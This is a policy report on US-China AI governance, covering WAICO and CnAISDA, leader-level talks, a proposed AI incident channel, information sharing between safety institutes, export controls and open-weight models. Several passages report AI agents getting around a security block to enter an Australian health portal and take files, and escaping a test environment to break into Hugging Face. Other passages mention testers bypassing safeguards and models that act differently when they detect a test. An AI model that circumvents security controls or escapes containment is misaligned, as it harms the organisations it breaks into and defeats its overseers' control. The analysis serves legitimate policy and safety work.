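Geopolitechs predicted that the new organisation, WAICO, would take over from CnAISDA, and in some respects this is happening. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and the foreign minister's signature, and TC260 already treats it as the place for international cooperation. Foreign governments that want to discuss AI governance with Beijing will increasingly hear about WAICO.

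However, CnAISDA and WAICO have different jobs. DigiChina quoted CnAISDA's description of itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions". If WAICO is to be the independent organisation its agreement describes, it cannot represent China in that way, because it must also speak for Brazil, Indonesia and more than thirty other countries. WAICO's members are governments, and few of their countries have frontier developers or institutes that test their models, while CnAISDA's contacts are scientists and officials from countries that do.

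China used both channels in July 2026. It signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and in the same month CnAISDA held a meeting there that drew members of delegations from four countries in the International Network. Beijing could hardly have reached those delegates through WAICO, because none of the four countries is reported to have joined it.

WAICO is therefore likely to become China's main voice on AI governance among developing countries, while CnAISDA is likely to remain China's contact for foreign safety institutes. That could change if WAICO set up a scientific office and hired the people who now speak for CnAISDA, or if the US and Chinese governments came to rely on direct talks with each other. CnAISDA would be easy to abandon, because it has no staff to dismiss and its members would carry on with their own work.

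## US-China government talks and the incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI directly since 2024, apart from a long break after President Trump returned to office. These talks between officials are called Track 1, to distinguish them from Track 2 talks between experts who don't represent their governments.

| Meeting | Who led or took part | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
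| Geneva, May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | Agreement in principle to hold government talks |
| New York, September 2026 | Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer; He Lifeng | First AI exchange under Trump |
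| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Spoken commitments, but no joint text on AI |

### Geneva, Lima and the break

Biden and Xi agreed to the first government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, the same month as the Bletchley summit. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, according to Asia Society. The leaders of the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which handles relations with the United States rather than AI.

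Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. This may be slightly too harsh, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the internet regulator as supporting agencies on the Chinese side. But the diplomats were in charge, and in Geopolitechs' view the two governments also wanted different things. China treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

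Accounts of the agenda differ too. Brookings says the meeting focused on military uses of AI. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, mentions technological risks and global governance.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a Sandia National Laboratories report, describes the results of the dialogue as modest. In July 2026, Asia Society's analysts still considered the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers a single decision and required no model testing.

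The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's position both ended with the change of American administration. Asia Society's analysts attribute this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

### The first talks under Trump

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. CCTV News reported that they agreed to start government talks on AI, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they did not formalise the dialogue at the time. By July, Bessent, the treasury secretary, was set to lead the American side, according to Reuters sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the first meeting to settle at most some basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model.

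Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic and trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of consultations on economics and trade.

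Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the two governments now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for both governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work.

The timing was awkward because twelve days earlier the National Security Agency and two other American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

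### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders still agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, and each government published its own account.

The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported its main terms for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On the Chinese side, Xinhua published a list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI appears after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

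| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's account does not support this, since it uses "AI" throughout. In November, Xinhua's Chinese report on Shenzhen used "super intelligence" (超级智能) only when paraphrasing Trump, and used the ordinary word for AI (人工智能) for Xi.

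The difference in names probably doesn't change the channel's scope in practice, because Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Taken literally, the term would exclude almost every system that has caused trouble so far. A future dispute over whether a less capable system counts would be easier to avoid if both governments had used the same term.

The two accounts also differ slightly on dates. The American wording allowed for a meeting in October, but China promised an exchange in a different month. Both accounts refer to the "next" meeting, so the governments evidently counted the New York talks as the first, although those took place before the leaders had formally agreed to create the dialogue.

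### What came out of Shenzhen

Officials had hoped for more from the leaders' third meeting of the year. In October, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) reported that the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that trade took up much of the public discussion.

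*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026) is the official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, published by Xinhua. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not indicate whether the plan will cover AI.

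Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

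The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent made the most concrete claim, that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal (*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026) quotes him as adding that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

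If both leaders meant this, it goes well beyond Lima, because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. But only Bessent has given a detailed version. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI but not the armed forces, and Faisal found that neither government had released a joint text or explained how it would enforce the promise. The two leaders did issue a joint statement on reducing nuclear risks with Vladimir Putin, who was also in Shenzhen.

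It remains unconfirmed whether the AI dialogue met in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" it, and he and He Lifeng were both due to be there, so they could easily have discussed AI without calling it a session of the dialogue. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions no such session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November.

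### How the incident channel would work

Suppose agents built by an American company escape their test environment and break into a Chinese hospital's network. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face, an American company, in July. Somebody at the developer first has to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An official then decides whether it is serious enough to warn a designated person in Beijing. That person has to find someone who can interpret the warning, alert the hospital and perhaps ask the US government for technical help. Each government must also decide whether the other is telling the truth.

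Public statements cover only a few parts of this process.

| Question | What officials have said | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Serious incidents; in September, Bessent spoke of threats to national security | The threshold, and whether accidents, criminal misuse and military systems all count |
| Who sends the warning? | Either country, about its own models | Which agency sends it and how that agency learns of the incident |
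| Who receives it? | No office named | The contact person and any technical adviser |
| What should it contain? | It should be prompt | The deadline and the information required |
| What follows? | No procedure announced | Any duty to reply, investigate, help or shut down a model |

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said what kinds of incident would qualify or what notice each side would give. These gaps remained on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

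An incident reported by CCTV News shows how much depends on the definition. In June, an OpenAI agent that was collecting medical data ran into a security block, found another way into an Australian government health portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. The company apologised publicly on 28 September. If the portal had been Chinese, this would probably have been the sort of event the channel is for. But a government can't pass on a warning until the company that first discovers the problem reports it.

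In the other case, which CCTV News attributes to CNN, American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. The error arose because an analyst relied on a false answer, not because a model had escaped or attacked anything. If the ship had been Chinese, the two governments would have needed to talk urgently, but perhaps not through this channel. Their armed forces plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's list from September. Neither government has said which channel should handle an incident involving military AI.

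It is also unclear whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society and a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV News around the start of October that he understood it was already running. On 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Rudd may have known of some early contact between officials, but nobody has published a procedure, a test message or the name of a contact person.

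Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and others compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The hotline was an encrypted telegraph link for written messages, and it began operating in August 1963, two months after the two governments signed the memorandum that created it. It connected leaders who controlled their own missiles, whereas engineers at a private company may be the first to know of an AI emergency. The emergency may surprise the government responsible for sending the warning as much as the one receiving it.

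### Bessent's offer to discuss testing

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went beyond incidents and said the United States expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected an exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. The Straits Times reported the speech in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

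This was an American expectation, not an agreed agenda. The official Chinese accounts repeat the second part, on human control, but not the first. In its September list, China promises only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Bessent and Greer held a video call with He four days before the speech, and Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions drugs, deportations and telephone fraud, but not model testing.

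Chinese officials may oppose such an exchange, or they may not want to announce one before they have decided what to offer. Readouts are selective, so the omission is weak evidence of a refusal. Still, nobody outside the American government has grounds to treat the exchange as settled.

In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri makes a good argument for putting testing on the agenda. An incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri was writing as an individual and asked for more than Bessent had offered. Two governments can exchange best practices without requiring companies to follow them.

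Bessent has a role in testing because the Treasury is one of the three departments in charge of the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June. However, the technical expertise for testing is outside the Treasury.

### Talks without the institutes

Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA appears in the two governments' main September terms or in the published accounts of who attended the talks. Either could have prepared briefing papers or sent unnamed advisers. CAISI would be the obvious source of such advice for the US government, but China's source is less obvious because CnAISDA has no testers of its own.

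The people closest to the institutes have been more visible as commentators than in the talks. Lim and Kok interviewed Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding head was Fu Ying of CnAISDA. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer, lead author of the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, said that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. An exchange on testing could address that worry directly, but it would need a participant who could answer detailed questions about CAISI's work.

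Having finance and trade officials lead the talks has advantages. He Lifeng outranks the ministers whose agencies regulate AI, whereas the foreign ministry officials who led in Geneva could not direct those agencies. Bessent can take a problem to the president. The two men also have many other reasons to keep in touch, so their conversations about AI do not depend on one small office surviving, as the Geneva channel apparently did.

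The disadvantage of having the same officials handle trade and the incident channel is that either government can use AI safety as leverage in trade talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. Chinese negotiators had already complained about American trade restrictions in the call on 6 November. The trade truce that the leaders extended in September runs only until 10 January 2027, although BigGo Finance reported that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. If the truce collapses, these officials will have to manage a trade war alongside a channel that depends on prompt replies.

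Trade negotiators also tend to start with easier issues. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. Farm deals may help the relationship, but they won't settle how to classify an AI incident.

### Could a narrow channel work?

The best argument for starting without technical counterparts is that the first message in a crisis may not be technical. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know whether the US government had ordered the attack. A senior US official could reply within minutes that a company had lost control of its system and was trying to stop it. This could prevent retaliation even if officials on neither side understood how the agents had escaped.

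Sun says the channel does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities. He would add designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures, all of which ordinary officials could agree on. The channel also avoids the problem that has troubled the evaluators, because either country can report an attack on a hospital without first reconciling Chinese and American test scores. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents together would be an important starting point.

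Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the notification system is easily achievable but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. There is precedent for such doubt, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Harjani also points out that the plan leaves out private companies, which build the models and would probably detect most incidents first.

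Governments also have an incentive not to report. Disclosing a dangerous failure in one of its country's models tells a government's main rival about a weakness, and perhaps gives that rival a reason to demand restrictions. A Chinese official might fear that Washington would use the warning to justify tighter chip controls, and an American official might hesitate to reveal how capable an unreleased model was at hacking. Both could wait until they were certain, and by then the warning would be of little use.

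The new channel is more likely to last than the Geneva talks were because more powerful people are responsible for it and they meet more often. It is more doubtful that the channel can carry useful warnings. Bessent and He may be enough to pass on a message such as "this was an accident, and we are stopping it". But if the warning were that a model anyone can download can attack a common type of hospital software, the recipient would need to know which version of the model was involved, which flaw it exploited and how to defend against it. In Geneva, one side sent technical experts and the other sent diplomats. Judging by what is publicly known about the new channel, such a warning could pass from one senior economic official to another without reaching anyone able to check it.

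The two governments could easily fix that by giving each political contact a technical deputy, for example from CAISI on the American side and from CAICT or the national computer emergency response centre on the Chinese side. The deputies could agree on a short form for warnings and practise with invented incidents. They would not need to sit in on the trade talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the contacts without having to settle what "minimum guardrails" means.

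## What institutes could share and what stops them

Safety institutes have much information that would be useful to others before any incident occurs, such as how to score a hacking test or which phrasing defeats a model's safeguards. Some of it is much safer to share than the rest. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding what the British and American institutes should give to the International Network.

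### A test with two questions

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, starts from information that would be useful to share because it helps institutes agree about risks, trust one another or avoid repeating each other's work. The institute that holds it then asks two questions:

1. Does it include potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research on AI capabilities or increase national security risks?

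| Answers | Tier | Proposal | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No to both | "No Brainers" | Share with the Network by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, test software, definitions of an AI incident |
| At least one unclear, neither yes | "Gray Area" | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | Preliminary research, risk estimates and forecasts, detailed test methods, results for models already released |
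| At least one yes | "High Trust" | Do not share with the Network for now, but perhaps with a trusted ally | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, weights and other trade secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

Whether institutes can share information depends partly on its timing and level of detail. A pre-release test result belongs in the top tier until the model comes out, then moves to the Gray Area. A full report of a break-in at an AI company could help thieves steal a model, but Thurnherr thinks institutes might be able to share a less detailed version.

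Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and admits that the categories are broad, since results on some subjects can be far more sensitive than results on others. The proposal covers only the Network, to which China does not belong. Thurnherr warns that leaks could help competing states catch up, but does not discuss how to treat a Chinese institute.

### Would a Chinese recipient change the answer?

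The last column below extends Thurnherr's two questions to China.

| What an institute knows | Tier | Who gains | What could go wrong | With a Chinese recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods | No Brainers | All testers, and companies that face fewer conflicting demands | Every institute repeats the same mistake | No change |
| Test software | No Brainers | Institutes with few engineers | Very little | No change |
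| Test questions | Gray Area | Institutes that want to repeat a test | Developers train on the answers, and attackers learn how to bring out a dangerous ability | Riskier |
| Results for released models | Gray Area | Users, defenders and other testers | Rivals or criminals learn which abilities to pursue | Slightly riskier |
| Results for unreleased models | High Trust | Governments that need time to prepare | Trade secrets leak and companies stop cooperating | Much riskier |
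| Weaknesses in safeguards | No tier of their own | The developer | Attackers use the weakness before anyone repairs it | Depends on whose model it is |
| Incident reports | Definitions are No Brainers, detailed company reports High Trust | Whoever is under attack | The report reveals flaws that are still open | Stronger case for sharing if China is affected |

Institutes can share methods and software with little difficulty. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used Britain's free testing software, and the Network's guide to best practice is public.

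Test questions are harder to share because the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI also build models. If the questions got into a model's training data, its scores would rise even if its abilities had not improved. CAISI would also lose the private tests that made its doubts about DeepSeek V4 credible. American developers could misuse the questions in the same way, so CAISI and Scale AI keep their chemistry questions from everyone. Institutes could still exchange a few retired questions to show how their tests work.

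Institutes can choose how much detail to publish about released models. When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models in July 2026, they named the Chinese model but not its leading American rivals. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2. Readers in Beijing could therefore see the size of the gap without learning which American model would be most useful to an attacker.

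Keeping weaknesses and incidents secret from China can delay repairs. If British testers find a way around the safeguards of a Chinese model, a company in China has to fix it, so the testers would have good reason to tell that company before telling most members of the Network. By contrast, a Chinese institute has no need to know of a weakness in an American model until the developer has fixed it.

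Thurnherr's category of cyber incidents covers attacks on AI companies. An AI agent breaking into a Chinese network is a different kind of incident, because the victim needs to know quickly what the agent did and how to stop it.

### Company confidentiality and classified tests

Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information if an institute shares their secrets too widely, especially if the institute cannot demand the information or does not know what to ask for. A leak to a Chinese competitor would be among the worst outcomes for a company.

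An institute can ask the company for permission to share its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both described publicly how government testers had got past their protections, after making repairs. An institute can also wait until a model is released, or leave out the model's name. None of this helps if the danger lies in a model that is about to be released and its developer objects to any warning. The institutes would depend less on companies' goodwill if they had a legal right to the information. Thurnherr says this change would require new thinking about what to share.

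Classification is a harder limit because a company's permission cannot remove it. American officials could not give a Chinese counterpart the questions or thresholds in the secret cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026. They may still be able to share something derived from secret work. According to Asia Society, for example, the Energy Department helped Anthropic develop a nuclear filter, and other developers are receiving the method behind it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

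Asia Society's analysts think chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchange between China and the United States, since neither wants weapons knowledge to spread to third parties. They describe cyber operations as particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, but they also list cybersecurity among the risks cooperation should start with. These positions are compatible if the first cyber talks cover defence but not how each side measures a model's ability to carry out attacks.

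### Export controls and BAAI

BAAI is the only CnAISDA member whose place on the US Entity List has come up in discussions of the coming talks. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a rule that took effect on 25 March 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused BAAI and another Beijing organisation of acquiring American items to support China's military modernisation. It said they had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but named no particular project. Asia Society's analysts attribute the listing to the Biden administration, although Trump had been back in office for two months by then.

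Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by American export rules now needs a licence, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. The requirement also covers some goods made outside the United States. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. The Treasury leads the AI talks with China, but it could not remove BAAI on its own, even if it wanted the academy's engineers to take part.

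BAAI objected that its research is publicly accessible and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). It called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. These points support the case for working with it on safety, but they do not answer the accusation, because an army can also use published research.

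The listing does not forbid conversation with BAAI, and it does not apply to the other seven members of CnAISDA. American export rules also generally exclude published information, so BAAI's researchers can read the Network's guide. That exclusion would not cover unpublished attack code. The listing probably discourages more contact than it legally restricts, since a cautious official or company lawyer may avoid any meeting that BAAI attends.

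American controls can also shut out allies. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 also covered Mythos 5, and it barred foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos earlier that month, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It argues that cutting off allied governments and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust countries would need in a shared crisis. An institute in Shanghai could not plan a joint test at all, and even one in London cannot plan with much confidence if its access may end overnight.

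China is considering barriers of its own. In mid-2026 its commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating any leak of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law.

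In October, China published draft export controls for public comment. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that they would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Depending on the final wording, a Shanghai laboratory might need permission to send a foreign institute a working attack produced in its test.

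### The dispute over copying

American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, which makes it harder for institutes to share test transcripts. When three of the Network's institutes got different scores for the same model in 2024, they found the cause by reading each other's transcripts. But transcripts of a closed American model contain its output, and a laboratory that builds its own models could train on the thousands of answers an evaluator might request to check a score.

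Beijing replies that the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News. Neither side is likely to persuade the other, but testers can avoid the dispute by comparing their methods on a model whose weights are public. Sharing transcripts from such a model reveals nothing that the other laboratory could not produce itself.

### Does testing require access?

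Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. Asia Society's analysts note that in Washington this can easily sound like pressure for sensitive American technology. One side may then be discussing cyber defence while the other is discussing access.

The Chinese argument is largely right about testing. CAISI tests American models with their outer safeguards switched off because tests of the public version can miss what a model is able to do. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their products in China. The Shanghai laboratory has still tested released models from both companies, but it has published no tests of Mythos.

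The dispute centres on Anthropic's model Mythos because it is very good at finding software flaws. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the model, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, summarising a *New York Times* report, describes alarm at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

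The refusal is easy to defend, since anyone who can test Mythos's hacking ability can also use it to hack. But Chinese officials have reason to worry about a model they cannot examine. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a country that promotes open AI abroad while privately fearing a closed American model. Sources told The Straits Times that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. According to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

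China's cyber defenders could get some of what they need without access to Mythos. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected companies and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and browsers. When the maker of a widely used browser fixes a flaw, its Chinese users benefit too. These repairs do little for software made and used only in China. To judge how dangerous the model is, Chinese officials would still have to rely on published British and American results, or on a demonstration that Anthropic controlled.

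### What open weights change

Anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models, but the strongest American models stay on their developers' servers. British and American institutes can therefore learn a great deal about Chinese models without China's help, while Chinese institutes can learn about the best American ones only as far as American companies and the US government allow.

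The United States has little reason to trade test results for released models, because it already has its own figures for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. A Chinese institute could mostly offer a second set of results for the same models. China has more to gain from such an exchange than the United States does.

An American company that discovers a dangerous ability after launch can add a filter or withdraw the model, but a Chinese company that releases its weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The British and American institutes therefore most need a warning from China before a developer releases the weights. Only the developer, and perhaps a Chinese regulator or laboratory, could give that warning. China most needs information about closed American models. Each side has information the other needs, but both kinds fall into Thurnherr's High Trust tier.

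Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

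Chinese developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves, so a tester with the weights still does not see everything. The weights also don't include the software around a model, which determines whether it can run programs or open a user's files.

The asymmetry may shrink if the United States releases more open models or China restricts its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models to counter China's. In China, legal experts at a roundtable in May proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models. It is uncertain whether the government will adopt anything like this, and Moonshot still published the weights of its newest model in November. If Beijing closed its best models, British and American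 testers would be in the position Chinese testers are in now, and would probably be more sympathetic to the argument about access.

### A hypothetical warning

Suppose testers at UK AISI examine a model whose weights a Chinese company published two weeks ago. They find that participants with little training can use it to break into control software used by many water companies, including some in China, and that none of them managed it without the model. Nobody has carried out a real attack yet.

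| Whom the institute could tell | Existing link | What the recipient could do | Where the message stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ministers and cyber defenders | Same government | Warn water companies and ask the software's maker for a repair | They cannot withdraw the model |
| CAISI | Memorandum of 2024 and joint tests | Repeat the test and alert American security agencies | CAISI has no authority to act on the result |
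| International Network | Membership | Warn utilities in other member countries | China is not a member |
| The Chinese developer | No known standing arrangement | Filter its own service and strengthen the next version | It cannot recall the copies |
| CnAISDA | Contacts at Tsinghua | Find the right expert, perhaps at CAICT | No permanent staff and no known procedure for warning regulators |
| Chinese government | Embassies, or the US-China channel through Washington | Warn Chinese water companies and restrict services at home | No published route to an official who can assess the warning |

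The British institute could act within hours. It would give the technical details to the software's maker and the model's developer, and send everyone else a shorter warning that named the model, the affected software and the seriousness of the threat. How much to include depends on Thurnherr's second question, because the exact instructions given to the model would help an attacker as much as a defender.

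CAISI would probably hear next, because Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes in April 2024, as CSIS noted. If Britain agreed, American officials could then try to use the incident channel.

A warning from Washington about this Chinese model would run into two problems of definition. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each country to warn the other about incidents involving its own models, and this model is not American. Chinese officials could also reasonably reply that there has been no incident, since nobody has attacked a water company. If they accepted the warning anyway, it would go to the office of Vice Premier He Lifeng or whomever he had chosen. Neither government has published a procedure for handling alerts, so outsiders can't tell whether it would go any further.

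CnAISDA might handle a technical warning better, at least informally. A British tester who knew someone at Tsinghua could ask for an introduction to CAICT's engineers, who could repeat the test and tell the industry ministry. But a warning about water supplies should not depend on personal contacts.

Sharing in the other direction is no easier. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory found the problem first, it could tell the developer and Chinese officials, but it has no known regular channel to London or Washington. Its staff might hesitate to use a personal contact while the government was discussing new penalties for leaks.

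When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It released the weights in November. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

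Moonshot may have kept its promise, because Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. But anyone could by then download a model with roughly the hacking ability that the US government had kept from all foreigners half a year earlier. The institute may have warned Moonshot or Chinese officials privately, but its public warning was a blog post that defenders and attackers could read at the same time.

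### Four designs for cooperation

Exchanging only methods would be the easiest first step. It fits Thurnherr's lowest tier and resembles what Bessent offered in November. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, evaluate models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and build test environments that really contain them. Neither country would have to accept binding limits for these exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis also preferred standards and guidelines to arms control, for which he thought the necessary data did not exist.

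This design's weakness is that neither side learns anything about a particular dangerous model. Its boundary is also awkward, since how to contain an agent is safe to discuss, while how to get the best hacking performance out of one falls in the Gray Area.

In parallel testing, each country would run the same tests under the same conditions in its own laboratories and exchange the results. The two sides could begin with an open model such as GLM-5.2 and compare logs until their scores agreed. Each would then test its own closed models and share only the scores, keeping the weights and transcripts within its borders.

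This would produce real information about models, but the other side could not check it. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous ability could report a low score, or choose a weaker version of the model to test. Thurnherr objects to too much common work for a different reason, because institutes that stop testing in different ways may all miss the same thing. The two sides could reduce that risk by adding some tests of their own to the shared set.

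A neutral country could check scores that neither side trusts the other to report. Singapore is an obvious candidate because its institute has led much of the Network's testing and its regulator has worked with Chinese partners. American and Chinese developers could let Singaporean testers query their models and publish only the agreed results. But the June directive would have shut Singaporeans out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and China's new controls might do the same for Chinese models. Developers would also have to trust another government with their secrets. A neutral laboratory is hardly necessary for models that anyone can download.

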